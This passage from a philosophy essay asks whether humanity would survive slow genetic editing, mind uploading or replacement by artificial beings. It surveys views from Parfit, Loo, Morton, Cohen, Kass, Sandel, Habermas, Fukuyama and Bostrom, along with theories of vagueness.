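Finneron-Burns explains why bodies belong in the definition by using the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may make no difference from the cosmic point of view whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive, arguing that people need a good reason to let such a feeling guide their choices, including their choices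 about policy. That may be asking too much, since parents don't need an argument before they favour their own children.

A more awkward problem is that kinship doesn't always depend on having a human body. A man whose mother had uploaded her mind, and who talked to her every Sunday, might feel closer to her than to any stranger with a human body. If our feelings of kinship are the reason for including bodies in our account of humanity, they might also be a reason for including her.

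### Shared history and mutual recognition

In *On the survival of humanity*, Finneron-Burns discusses another case from Frick (2017), in which humans continue to exist, but in separate generations that each start from scratch and have no idea that anyone lived before them. Frick says that the species survives, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". These people have human bodies and minds but lack a shared past.

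According to the historical theorist Zoltán Simon's *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* (2018), the idea that history makes humanity one thing is fairly recent. Between about 1750 and 1850, European thinkers began to treat history as one process instead of many separate histories. This single history needed a subject, and they chose humanity. Kant held that our natural capacities for reason could develop fully only in the species, never in one person. Hegel saw history as humans becoming aware that all of them are free. In several of these accounts, humanity did not yet have its proper unity and would achieve it through history. Postcolonial and gender scholars later criticized the universalism of these accounts.

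Simon thinks the prospect of posthumans brings in a new main character that takes over from humanity. But the Marquis de Condorcet, one of the first to tell the story of human progress, thought human beings could go on improving with no limit except the life of the planet. He could have regarded slow editing as a late chapter in the same story. The events themselves don't seem to settle whether humanity's story would be continuing or a different one would have begun.

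A history account also needs a standard for how much people must know about the past. Most people who ever lived knew little about anyone before their great-grandparents. For over ten thousand years, people in the Americas and in Eurasia knew nothing of each other, yet they were one humanity. A better requirement would be something like Parfit's overlapping chains, in which each generation learns from the one before, even if nobody remembers the beginning. Frick's generations have no such chain, but there is one in slow editing and in the case of artificial children, because humans raise the first of those children.

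The philosopher Adam Morton adds that the connection should be mutual. He extends Parfit's view of what matters in survival from individuals to the whole species, and thinks we care about future humans mainly because they will see the world much as we do and because they and we will think of each other as "us". If our descendants tortured children as an art form and regarded us as deluded primitives, they would not be "us". Morton thinks that if they were in a rivalry with an unrelated species that cared about what we care about most, we should help the other species.

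Morton doesn't demand that successors share all our values. Wiser beings would have thought things through more deeply than we can, and it is enough that their values developed from ours. He expects that within a couple of centuries there could be creatures as different from us as we are from *Australopithecus*, so he considers these questions practical.

Recognition is hard to use as a test because it can hold at every step of a change and still fail between the first step and the last. If humanity were edited slowly, each generation would recognise its parents and its children, but the first might be horrified by the last. Plenty of our own ancestors would be horrified by us. A twelfth-century monk might see a secular city as the ruin of everything he valued, and we would answer that our values grew out of his. But descendants who torture children could say the same to us, so we need a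 way to tell development from corruption that doesn't just depend on whether we like the result.

Designers could also create beings with this recognition built in. The beings in the killing case might revere the people they replaced and call themselves human. Their victims probably would not recognize them in return, which is presumably why Morton requires recognition to be mutual.

### Loo's desire-first account

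In her 2021 doctoral thesis, *On the Survival of Humanity*, the philosopher Jane Loo argues that we have taken the wrong approach to the question of what humanity is and how it persists. She finds that we can't use existing accounts of what makes a group the same group over time to work out who humanity is, because philosophers built them for other purposes. She then considers an account designed for this question, but finds that nobody can apply it without extra assumptions, which cause further problems.

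Loo criticizes these accounts for all being *metaphysics-first*. They appeal to facts that settle a group's identity whatever its members think about it, but she holds that humanity's identity depends partly on perspective. On her *desire-first* account, both who belongs to humanity now and what would count as its survival depend partly on the desires of its putative members, meaning those who might turn out to belong. She concludes that humanity can outlive *Homo sapiens* if this is the right kind of account and if we have a certain class of desires about humanity's survival. She doesn't claim to know whether it can, but offers her account as a way to find out by examining what we want.

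Some philosophers hold a similar view about individuals. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller survey theories on which being the same person depends in some way on desires, behaviour or conventions. As *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* explains, conventionalists think, very roughly, that tomorrow's person will be me because of the way my concern is organised. Most of us assume the reverse, that I care about that person because they will be me.

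*Surviving, to Some Degree* works through an example with numbers. Freddie's employer, a mining company, scans him so that it can build a duplicate if a collapse kills him. The mine has an 80% chance of collapsing. Mining pays 100, and if Freddie dies his duplicate gets the money. He could have a very good coffee instead, which is worth 50 to him. If Freddie regards the duplicate as being himself to degree *s*, then mining is worth

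0.8 × 100 × *s* + 0.2 × 100 = 80*s* + 20.

Just after a scan, *s* might be 0.9, which makes mining worth 92, so Freddie goes down the mine. Nine months later, the duplicate would lack nine months of his memories, so *s* might have fallen to 0.25. Mining is now worth 40, and he has the coffee instead. The two options are equal in value when *s* is 0.375. His friend Jemima doesn't think a duplicate would be her to any degree, so she takes the same risks however recent her scan, and neither of them seems irrational.

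If humanity's survival also came in degrees, we wouldn't need to look for the last human generation as humanity was slowly edited over generations. The tenth generation might be humanity to degree 0.9 and the fortieth to degree 0.3. But Freddie's choices don't prove that survival comes in degrees, because he would make the same choices if he expected to die outright and cared nine-tenths as much about his duplicate as about himself. The case for calling it partial survival rests partly on a preference for a simpler metaphysics.

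Freddie and Jemima can disagree without trouble because each is judging their own survival. The obvious problem for a desire-first account is that humanity has billions of members with conflicting desires. Elon Musk welcomes the growing implant, for example, while Torres regards it as a step towards our replacement. If each person's desires determine what counts as humanity for that person, then Musk's humanity may survive while Torres's dies out, and the two aren't really disagreeing, which is hard to believe. If the majority decides, humanity's survival could depend on a close vote, and might change with the next one.

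It is also unclear whose desires should count. Most uploads would presumably want to count as humanity, but whether their desires matter depends on whether they are members, which is the question those desires were supposed to settle. Including every putative member avoids ruling uploads out in advance, though somebody still has to decide who is a putative member. If the desires of later generations count, parents could edit their children to approve of whatever humanity had become. Counting only present desires avoids this problem but lets us decide for everyone who comes after us, and we would hardly have accepted the Victorians making that decision for us.

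### Continuing humanity and being recognised as its continuation

Loo and Morton both give people's attitudes a role in determining whether humanity persists. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) offers a useful formal way to separate that role from the facts about what came from what. The framework is mainly for AI systems that engineers retrain or copy, but it also covers legal and biological succession.

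Shkrob starts with a thing or characteristic, γ, that somebody wants to trace through a series of changes. For each change, a relation specifies which later items are compatible descendants of which earlier ones. Let *L*₀ contain only γ, and let each later set *L*ᵢ contain all the descendants of the members of *L*ᵢ₋₁. There are then three possibilities:

- γ is *preserved* if every set has exactly one member.
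- γ is *diluted* if no set is empty but at least one has several members.
- γ is *dead* if any set is empty. All the later sets are then empty too.

If we treat the whole population as one item, humanity is preserved under slow editing, however strange it becomes. An upload with three copies is diluted, which means only that it has several descendants. If humans are killed and other beings are built in their place, the answer depends on which relation we use to link the two. Ghiselin and Hull would not link them, so on their view humanity is dead. Bostrom could link them. Shkrob leaves the choice of relation to whoever uses the framework, so we can use it to find where people disagree but not to decide who is right.

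Recognition is a further step, in which somebody applies a rule about which descendants inherit the original's status. Shkrob proves that a rule based only on the structure can't always pick a single heir. If a symmetry of the structure swaps two descendants, any such rule must treat them alike. For example, the equation *x*² + 1 = 0 has two solutions among the complex numbers, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them leaves the algebra unchanged, so nothing in the algebra determines which one to call "the" square root of −1. Similarly, if technicians copied the entire uploaded population onto two identical computers, no such rule could count only one copy as humanity. We could recognise both or neither, or choose one for a reason outside the structure, such as a treaty signed beforehand.

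Keeping the steps apart also allows for the possibility that people are mistaken. Slaveholders denied the full humanity of the people they enslaved, who were part of humanity all the same. So recognition by those in power can't be what makes someone a member. Loo could reply that the enslaved were putative members too, so their desires counted all along. It is less clear what she could say if everyone were mistaken. Suppose the artificial children have no conscious experience, and the last humans die believing that humanity lives on in them. Anyone who thinks those humans were wrong must believe that humanity's survival depends at least partly on something other than what people want.

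Wrongly excluding something from humanity may be impossible to undo. In Shkrob's framework, someone can make up for a wrongful exclusion only by recognising a descendant of whatever was excluded. If people decide that uploads aren't humanity and delete them all, there will be no descendants to recognise.

The table shows whether humanity still exists at the end of each case under each account, assuming the new beings are conscious, intelligent and living well. Descent distinguishes slow editing from the killing case most sharply. History and recognition can also distinguish them, but less certainly.

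| Account | 1. Slow editing | 2. Growing implant | 3. Copied minds | 4. Artificial children | 5. One-generation switch | 6. Killing and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living *Homo sapiens* | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Line of descent | Yes | Yes | No, unless copying counts as descent | No | Yes, though parents may contribute little | No |
| Capacities and achievements | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless competition removes them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
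| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | No, if "human" means *Homo sapiens* | Doubtful once machines do the reasoning | No | No | As in slow editing | As in slow editing |
| Shared history | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, later doubtful | Yes, if they take up our history | Yes, if parents pass it on | Doubtful, since nobody hands it down |
| Mutual recognition (Morton) | Between neighbours, perhaps not from first to last | Probably | Doubtful after many rounds | Probably, if upbringing goes well | Depends on parents and children | Probably not |
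| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members' desires (Loo) | Depends on the desires | Depends on the desires | Depends on the desires | Depends on the desires | Depends on the desires | Depends on the desires |

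## Whether the line between transformation and replacement matters

The accounts of what humanity is disagree about nearly every case, but we may not need to choose between them. Derek Parfit thought we could know everything important about someone's future without settling whether the person in it would still be them. One can argue for the same conclusion about humanity:

1. Humanity's persistence consists only in more particular facts: who descends from whom, what later people remember of earlier ones, which values they share and which institutions they keep up.
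2. Each of these relations can hold to any degree.
3. So somewhere between full survival and complete replacement, there is no fact about whether humanity survives.
4. What we have reason to care about in humanity's survival is these relations.
5. So the verdict "same" or "replaced" has no weight of its own.

Parfit adds in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that the possible answers to such an "empty" question are only different descriptions of the same course of events. Suppose we knew that the people of the year 3000 would carry none of our genes, read Homer, keep slaves and hold elections. If Parfit is right, being told whether they were still humanity would teach us nothing more about them.

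Reductionism is easier to accept about humanity than about persons. Many people believe they have a soul, or at least that there must be a yes or no answer to whether they will wake up tomorrow, but few feel that way about a group. Parfit's comparison was with a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start one with the same name and rules. We can ask whether it is the same club, but nobody supposes that the answer is a hidden fact. As Finneron-Burns notes, philosophers often write about humanity as though it were a corporate entity, and Toby Ord calls it "something greater than ourselves". But even a company that outlives its staff still consists of people, contracts and records. People who believe that God gave humankind a special status have the most reason to reject reductionism, since our successors might simply have that status or lack it.

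### A spectrum of possible successors

We can build a version of Parfit's Combined Spectrum for humanity from 100 features that link each generation to the one before, covering descent, memory, values and institutions. These give 101 possible next generations, only one of which will actually follow ours. At one end, ordinary parents have ordinary children. In the next case, one feature is missing, perhaps because designers have rewritten some genes, and each later case lacks one more. At the far end, engineers build beings out of raw materials who have no human ancestors, have never heard of us, want nothing that we want and live under none of our institutions.

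The middle cases are messier than in Parfit's version. Two generations could each lack half the features but differ in which half. One might consist of our biological children, who know our history but have thrown out our values and institutions. The other might consist of artificial beings who know nothing about us but share our values and run courts and universities like ours because their designers set them up to do so. Someone could easily think that humanity survives in one of these generations and not in the other. The philosopher William Alston called this *combinatorial vagueness*. A word like "religion" has several conditions, and nothing in our use of the word settles which combinations of them are enough. So we learn little from knowing that half the features are gone unless we also know which ones.

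In a reply to his critics, Parfit (1987) accepted a limit on examples like these. Many of our concepts presuppose a "scaffolding of natural facts", and if we imagine a world without those facts, it may be pointless to ask what we would say. The concept of humanity has such scaffolding because, until now, almost everyone with human parents has also had a human upbringing, a human language and a place in human institutions. Nobody has had to decide which of these makes someone one of us. Gene editing and uploading could remove the scaffolding in real life, and the question would then be practical even if the meaning of "humanity" didn't settle it.

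Some features may not come in degrees. If consciousness is either present or absent, there could be a sharp line somewhere in the spectrum, and it would matter enormously. But it would matter because of consciousness, and we would care about the same line in creatures unrelated to humanity.

### What theories of vagueness imply about the middle

The spectrum leads to a *sorites paradox*. Humanity survives if nobody replaces any of the 100 features. If it survives the replacement of some number of features, it surely survives the replacement of one more. But then it survives the replacement of all 100.

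Finneron-Burns raises the same problem about population. One survivor is not humanity, but it is unclear whether two or three would be. She takes this as further evidence that defining humanity as all living humans "lacks much useful meaning". That seems too harsh, because nobody can say how many hairs a bald man may have, and "bald" is still a useful word. Her own definition, which requires reason, culture and flourishing, is also vague at the boundaries.

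Philosophers have four main ways of resisting the paradox.

*Epistemicists*, such as Timothy Williamson, think there is a sharp boundary but we can't know where it is. Perhaps humanity survives the loss of 61 features but not 62. On their view, the way people use a word determines its boundary, but the connection is too complex for anyone to work out where the boundary falls. Slightly different usage would have put it somewhere else.

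*Supervaluationists*, following Kit Fine, think we have left the meaning of "humanity" unfinished. We could make it precise in many acceptable ways, such as by requiring 40 of the features, or 70. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable version, false if it is false on every version, and otherwise neither. "Humanity survives the loss of 50 features" would therefore be neither true nor false. Oddly, it would still be true that some single loss ends humanity, because every precise version has a cut-off, even though it would not be true of any particular loss that it ends humanity.

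*Degree theorists* think that truth comes in degrees. For example, "humanity survives" might be true to degree 1 − *n*/100 after *n* losses. In a common version of the logic, "if A, then B" falls short of full truth only by as much as B is less true than A. So "if humanity survives *n* losses, it survives *n* + 1" is true to degree 0.99. Each step looks true because it is almost true, but a hundred small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. A drawback is that nobody could explain why a claim should be true to degree 0.62 and not 0.63.

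*Contextualists*, such as Delia Graff Fara, think the boundary shifts with our purposes and attention. When we compare two neighbouring cases, we treat them alike, so we never find the boundary where we are looking. That would explain why, if humans were edited slowly over many generations, no generation would think humanity had ended with its parents.

Epistemicists reject the claim that in some middle cases there is no fact about whether humanity has survived. They think there is a sharp boundary, but it shouldn't worry a reductionist much, since it is hard to see why anyone should care about a line that would have been elsewhere if people had used a word a little differently. Vagueness doesn't show that the line is unimportant, though, since noon is different from midnight even if nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. The argument therefore depends mainly on its claim that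 only the underlying relations matter.

Gareth Evans raised a technical objection in 1978 to the idea that identity can be vague. If it were indeterminate whether humanity is the group that exists in the year 3000, that group would have a property that humanity lacks, that of being indeterminately identical to humanity. Two things with different properties can't be the same thing, so the group would not be humanity. David Lewis answered that the vagueness is in our words. "Humanity" could name any of many overlapping candidates, one ending in 2500 and another in 2501, and we have never decided which.

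This answer implies that there are many short-lived humanities. The equivalent for persons are *personites*, which are like people but don't last as long. Kowalczyk (2022) reports in *Johnston versus Johnston* that the philosopher Mark Johnston denies that personites exist, because they would have the same moral status as persons, which he finds untenable. Kowalczyk thinks a plausible ethics could accommodate personites even if they had that status. The problem seems milder for humanity, because if a candidate humanity ended at midnight on New Year's Eve in 2500 and everyone's lives went on as before, nobody would have lost anything.

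### Johnston's defence of ordinary concerns

Johnston also denies that reductionism makes identity unimportant. In *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, Bělohrad (2014) describes Johnston's view that concerns such as self-concern are *prima facie* justified whatever the right metaphysical theory is, so we may keep them unless we find a reason not to. People look forward to a holiday without first inferring from a belief in souls that they will be the ones on the beach, so they can still look forward to it if they learn that there are no souls. Likewise, a woman who wants humanity to survive may never have asked what its survival consists in. If she learns that it consists in descent, memory and so on, she knows more about what she wants and has no obvious reason to stop wanting it.

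Johnston also argued that Parfit's reasoning implies that nothing matters. If a fact matters only through the smaller facts that make it up, then pain matters only through the movements of particles, which don't matter in themselves. Parfit answered that his argument applies only where the larger fact is a matter of how we describe the smaller ones, and that being in pain is not such a fact. His answer works well for the middle of the spectrum, where we could describe the same events as transformation or replacement, but less well at the far end, where it seems we would have to say that humanity is gone.

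Bělohrad argues, against Johnston, that we do need a metaphysical theory to justify self-concern. Others resist Parfit on ethical grounds. Parfit thought that giving up false beliefs about identity might change some of our emotions and moral principles, and he argued for a more impersonal morality. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, a review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) strongly disagrees with that argument.

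Johnston's defence has less support when we apply it to humanity. People plan for their own futures every day, so self-concern is a well-tested habit, but hardly anyone has had to base a decision on whether their distant descendants would still be humanity. People care about their children, their languages and the causes they work for, and it isn't clear how much a separate concern for humanity's identity adds. We can reasonably keep that concern in ordinary cases, but it gives us little guidance in strange ones.

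### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers a different reason to care about replacement. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. He thinks we can value something as the particular thing it is, and also for its special relation to us.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first kind of valuing with Michelangelo. Suppose he had carved *David* from a unique material and later realised he could reuse the material to make a more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty should let him destroy *David*. Cohen would refuse, because he doesn't regard *David* as a mere container for beauty. By the same reasoning, building better beings would not fully make up for the loss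 of humanity.

Cohen himself applied the idea to human beings. He would not want genetic manipulation to remove all our bad features, even envy, because they belong to the package that makes us the creatures we cherish. He wanted to keep humans as they are because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". One attraction of this view is that he doesn't have to claim that evolution produced an especially good nature. If we had evolved differently, we would have had the same reason to keep that nature instead. A large enough gain can outweigh his bias, and he thought justice always does, but he thought we should still regret what we lose.

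The bias also favours whatever exists at the time. Pugh and colleagues point out that once *Eve* existed, the same bias would count against replacing it with a third statue. So if posthumans replaced us, Cohen's principle would then be a reason to preserve them. If human nature were edited slowly, each generation would have a reason to preserve the slightly different version that existed in its time.

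Cohen accepted some kinds of change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Pugh and colleagues call a change *organic* if it respects the value that already exists, which roughly means keeping a continuity of form and function and preserving our sense of a shared history. By this standard, the college could replace quills with computers but couldn't turn the chapel into a gym. Slowness alone doesn't make a change organic. Building a glass tower in the main quad would be wrong however slowly it was done, whereas wiring the college for electricity in a week wouldn't harm it.

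Their example of a change to humanity that goes too far is the suggestion that we could ensure all newborns are female. They accept that being organic is a matter of degree, with many borderline cases. This leaves Cohen closer to the reductionist than he first appears. He needs a difference between altering a thing and destroying it, but a reductionist can accept most of his view and regret each loss in proportion to its size.

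Cohen's reactions don't always fit this pattern. He imagined a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called this "surely a ghastly scenario". The man resembles someone halfway through Moravec's operation. Pugh and colleagues doubt that the scenario is ghastly, and people who already have artificial parts, such as hips, might also doubt it.

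They also notice a gap in applying Cohen's view to future generations. Only existing things can have the value of being the particular things they are, and future people don't exist yet. Unless humanity is itself an existing thing, this part of his objection covers only changes to people alive now. The biological view that a species is a single historical individual would fill the gap.

How much the line matters depends on why we should conserve things at all. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations, existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism, and favours the third. If our reason for preserving a thing lies in what our actions do to it, the line matters a great deal, because improving humanity would be good for it and replacing it would be bad for it, even if the resulting beings were the same. In the middle of the spectrum, there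 would then be no fact about whether we had helped humanity or destroyed it, which is a problem for using this view to judge slow editing.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, need not give identity a special role. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value can explain many of Cohen's examples. *David*, unlike *Eve*, has been admired for five centuries. On this explanation, replacing humanity would destroy something irreplaceable, but could still be worthwhile if the successors were good enough.

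### Frick and the value of humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick also objects to treating humanity as a means of producing value. He compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, or value for its own sake, and that keeping it going is the right response to that value.

If only the number of happy lives counted, many trillions of people living at once and then going extinct would be just as good as the same number spread over a much longer period. Frick can avoid this conclusion because cherishing something doesn't commit us to making more of it. As Finneron-Burns says, we can want the Great Sphinx to last without wanting more Sphinxes.

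But humanity, unlike the Sphinx, needs new members to last, and Finneron-Burns argues that this is a problem for Frick. If he means that we can value humans without making more of them, then we could value humans and still let them die out, a conclusion he has told her he doesn't intend.

Her comparison with a forest suggests a further problem. If foresters replace the oaks in a wood with pines, one tree at a time, there is always a wood, but anyone who loved the oaks has lost them. If the special capacities Frick lists are enough to give humanity its final value, the beings in the killing case would preserve that value as well as our own descendants would. If the value also depends on this particular humanity surviving, Frick needs something like Cohen's bias, and his view has the same unclear boundary. In either case, he doesn't think survival is enough, and wants humanity to survive "in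 a flourishing state".

### If humanity divides

Suppose half of humanity settles on Mars and the other half stays on Earth. Both halves edit their children's genes in different ways, until the two groups have as little in common with each other as with us. Both have kept our history and equal amounts of everything else that matters, and each calls itself humanity.

If humanity split into two branches, the case would be Parfit's division on a larger scale. If only one branch existed, many people would say that humanity had survived, but when both exist, neither has the better claim. If neither is humanity, then humanity has ended because it had two successful continuations instead of one.

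In a reply to Anthony Brueckner, Parfit (1993) said that identity is indeterminate in such a case, but that what matters could still survive in both people. Johnston agreed that someone about to divide could reasonably care about both successors. But he saw this as a sensible extension of ordinary concern to an odd case, not as a reason to think identity is unimportant in ordinary cases. Division might be less odd for humanity if people ever settle several planets.

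Unlike a person, a group can exist in two places at once, so both branches could be parts of the same humanity. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is all human beings, people living independently on different planets would still make up one humanity. This gets harder to believe as the branches drift apart. French and Romanian both come from Latin, but nobody calls them one language. Linguists can trace the sound changes without deciding whether Latin died or turned into its descendants.

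Now suppose the Martians die out. If the people on Earth are humanity, or part of it, then humanity has survived. That has some value, but it would be little comfort to anyone who cared about the Martians, and whatever existed only on Mars is lost whether or not we count the people on Earth as humanity.

### Which relations matter, and how much we can lose

If the reductionist is right, we can still condemn the killing case, because killing wrongs the people who die. But we can't accept slow editing and reject the one-generation switch just by calling one a transformation and the other a replacement. We would have to name something the switch damages, such as parents' ability to pass on what they know to children with very different minds.

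*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* describes a similar shift in the debate about individuals. The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes the metaphysics of identity from an "evaluative approach", which concerns what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable. We can ask the same about each of the relations that connect humanity over time.

Descent seems the easiest to give up if the others remain. Adoptive parents pass on a language, a home and much of their outlook but no genes, and nobody thinks their family has been replaced. Finneron-Burns would still object to the whole species losing descent, because she thinks kinship with our own kind matters. We can also lose many institutions over time, since almost none have lasted three thousand years. Losing them all at once would be worse, because schools, libraries and courts help preserve everything else.

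We already tolerate an enormous loss of memory, since nobody knows the name of anyone who lived twenty thousand years ago. A complete break between one generation and the next would be hard to accept, as in Frick's example of people who each start from scratch. We would tolerate less change in values. Most of us could accept descendants with unfamiliar religions or families, but not ones who felt no concern for anybody's suffering, even if they knew our history by heart.

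Small losses can also add up. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the values it received from the one before. Any two neighbouring generations would be very alike, but after forty generations only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of the original values would remain. If each generation kept 99%, the figure would be about 67%. Someone who cares only about an unbroken chain should be equally happy with both. Parfit gave more weight to direct connections, so he would have reason to prefer the second. (The calculation treats all values as equally likely to disappear, although people may take most care to pass on the ones they think most important.)

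Whether the line matters may depend partly on how partial we are entitled to be towards ourselves. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider whether we may resist radical departures from human nature simply because it is ours, as we may favour our own families and friends. They conclude that the versions of this argument suggested by Cohen and Bernard Williams are not a serious objection to many kinds of enhancement. Parents also keep favouring their children as the children change, and we might extend the same loyalty to descendants who are very unlike us.

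We may still need to draw the line for legal purposes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", and a court might one day have to decide whether "mankind" includes uploads. The judges could ask what the treaty is for and who would lose out under each reading, much as they do when deciding whether a merged company owes the old company's debts.

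## Human nature and the dignity of posthumans

People who object to posthumans often say that our descendants must keep human nature, which they consider more basic than our genes, memories or courts. If they are right, slow editing stops being transformation and becomes replacement in whichever generation human nature disappears, even if the people of that generation descend from us, read our books and think kindly of us. Opponents of using technology to alter human nature are called *bioconservatives*. Many of them also say that human nature gives us a special worth, or dignity, that posthumans would lack.

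### What human nature might be

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined human nature statistically in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), as the behaviour and characteristics typical of our species that come from our genes rather than our environment. Biologists can work with this definition because it doesn't require a species to have an essence. But a few people are born with a gene variant that protects them against HIV, and if doctors gave it to everyone, human nature in this sense would change and nobody would regret the change. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari quotes the philosopher Tim Lewens, who thinks that human nature, on any biologically respectable conception, has changed often and gives us no ethical guidance about enhancement.

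The philosopher Allen Buchanan criticised appeals to human nature in *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009). Whatever traits make up our nature, some of them are bad. Most of us can love, but we can also hate strangers and ignore distant suffering. Buchanan concludes that altering or even destroying human nature isn't bad in itself, and that whether it is bad depends on which traits we lose. A bioconservative could answer that the good and bad traits are inseparable. Fukuyama has suggested that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Buchanan sees no reason to assume that all our traits are that tightly connected, and where some are, we can leave those alone.

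He also denies that without human nature we would have no standard for judging what is good. We already judge human nature by other standards when we call cruelty one of its faults. He would rather drop the phrase "human nature" and discuss particular gains and losses. But someone could accept this and still think that beings without human nature would not be human. On that view, humanity would have been replaced, though the replacement might be an improvement.

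### Repugnance and gifts

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, starts his case for a ban on human cloning from disgust. In the central passage of *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), quoted by Econlib (2009), he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an adequate argument against eating human flesh, or against incest between a father and a consenting daughter, and whether failing to give one would make our horror suspect. His concern went beyond cloning. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, he urged Congress to pass a ban, saying it would give us some control over technologies that threaten to bring about a "post-human" future.

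Critics call this disgust the "yuck factor", and BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes their complaint that public policy should not depend on reactions that evolved to protect us from things like spiders. Disgust has also misled people before, as when many felt it at marriages between black and white people. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked in 1924 that nearly every biological invention looks indecent and unnatural to people who have never heard of it.

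In an interview reproduced in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, Kass more modestly calls repugnance a "wake-up call" containing a "germ of insight". This view is easier to accept, but it means that repugnance only gives us a reason to look more closely. If we then find nothing wrong, the disgust alone is weak evidence.

Kass argues separately, on grounds of dignity, that we should respect our nature as a special gift. He says that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. He predicts that people who mastered their own nature would end up drugged, mediocre and without longings, each a "contented cow", citing Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.

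Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which we wisely refuse. Bostrom also points out that Huxley's characters are not posthumans, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and their minds are weaker than ours. He would leave decisions about enhancement to individuals and parents, so that no ruler could impose one design on everybody. This would prevent Huxley's dictatorship, but people who could adjust their own feelings might each still choose contentment. Bostrom is right that Kass gives no evidence that this is inevitable, but freedom of choice does not rule it out.

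The political philosopher Michael Sandel also writes about gifts, but he is more concerned with what the wish to redesign people does to us. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004) he objects to the drive for mastery. He argues that parenthood teaches people to be open to what they didn't choose, and that parents who design a child lose some of that openness. He also expects parents who can choose their children's traits to take the blame for choosing badly. Successful people who no longer see their talents as luck, he adds, may feel less obligation to those who have done worse. He compares this to insurance, where healthy people share costs with the sick partly because nobody knows who will fall ill.

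Sandel allows medicine because he thinks healing respects the gift by restoring normal functioning, so he needs a line between healing and enhancement. Vaccines are hard to place, since nobody is naturally immune to smallpox. The philosopher Frances Kamm has replied that a desire for mastery could be a fault in someone's character without making their action wrong, just as a vain surgeon can be right to operate. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, sets this kind of objection aside because he is asking whether being posthuman would be good, which doesn't depend on what the desire for it reveals about us. That seems right, but it doesn't address Sandel's worry about solidarity, which is a prediction about how societies would change.

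Even if Sandel is right about the designers, he gives us little reason to think that the people they design are our replacements. If the fortieth generation of slow editing stopped editing, its children's traits would be as unchosen as those of our own children.

### Designed people and equality

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about parents choosing their children's genes. A teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject much of it, but she can't argue with a decision her parents made about her genome before she was born. Habermas fears that knowing about such a decision could restrict her choices in life. He also fears that it could damage the symmetrical relations between free and equal people, because her parents would have decided something about her that she could never decide about them. He makes an exception for preventing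 severe disease, because we can presume that the child would agree.

Bostrom answers that a designed person has as much choice as she would if chance had picked her genes, and perhaps more, since health, talent and self-control make more kinds of life possible than they rule out. He recalls that in the 1970s people wrongly predicted severe psychological damage in children who learned that their lives had begun in a test tube. He also imagines finding that playing Mozart to pregnant women makes their children more musical, and argues that nobody would ban the practice on the grounds that a child might one day feel her parents had programmed her to play the violin. He adds that if our descendants somehow disliked our improvements, their better technology would probably let them reverse the changes.

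These replies answer the worry about freedom well, but they are weaker against the worry about equality. Traits chosen by parents, unlike those left to chance, reflect someone's plans for the child, and a gifted violinist might resent having talents that her parents chose. How much this matters presumably depends on how specific the choice was, since a stronger immune system doesn't commit a child to any particular life.

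Habermas's view can also distinguish slow editing from the one-generation switch, because designers in the switch hold far more power over those who come after them. In slow editing, forty generations each make a small part of the decisions, and every generation but the first has itself been designed. In the switch, one undesigned generation decides everything for children whose minds it can barely understand.

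Fukuyama's more basic concern is equality. He thinks that if we strip away a person's accidental traits, such as skin colour, looks and social class, an essential human quality remains that entitles everyone to equal respect. He calls this quality "Factor X". It is the combination of reason, language, emotion and consciousness in a whole human being, rather than any one of them alone. He fears that if we altered it, we would lose the basis for treating people as equals.

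Fukuyama's Factor X is the most direct candidate for something whose loss would turn change into replacement. But we can't tell whether we still have it unless we know what it is. According to Vaccari, the legal scholar D. L. Tobey thinks Factor X is most plausibly a set of human capacities linked in complex ways. On that reading, posthumans might have more of it than we do. Fukuyama could answer that increasing one capacity may upset the balance among them, as it might in someone with an enormous intellect who couldn't feel grief. But some living people can't feel grief either, and he doesn't want to deny them equal respect.

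Bostrom thinks Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that extending it to posthumans would take it away from infants or disabled people. History suggests otherwise, since Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without anyone else losing theirs.

### What posthuman dignity would establish

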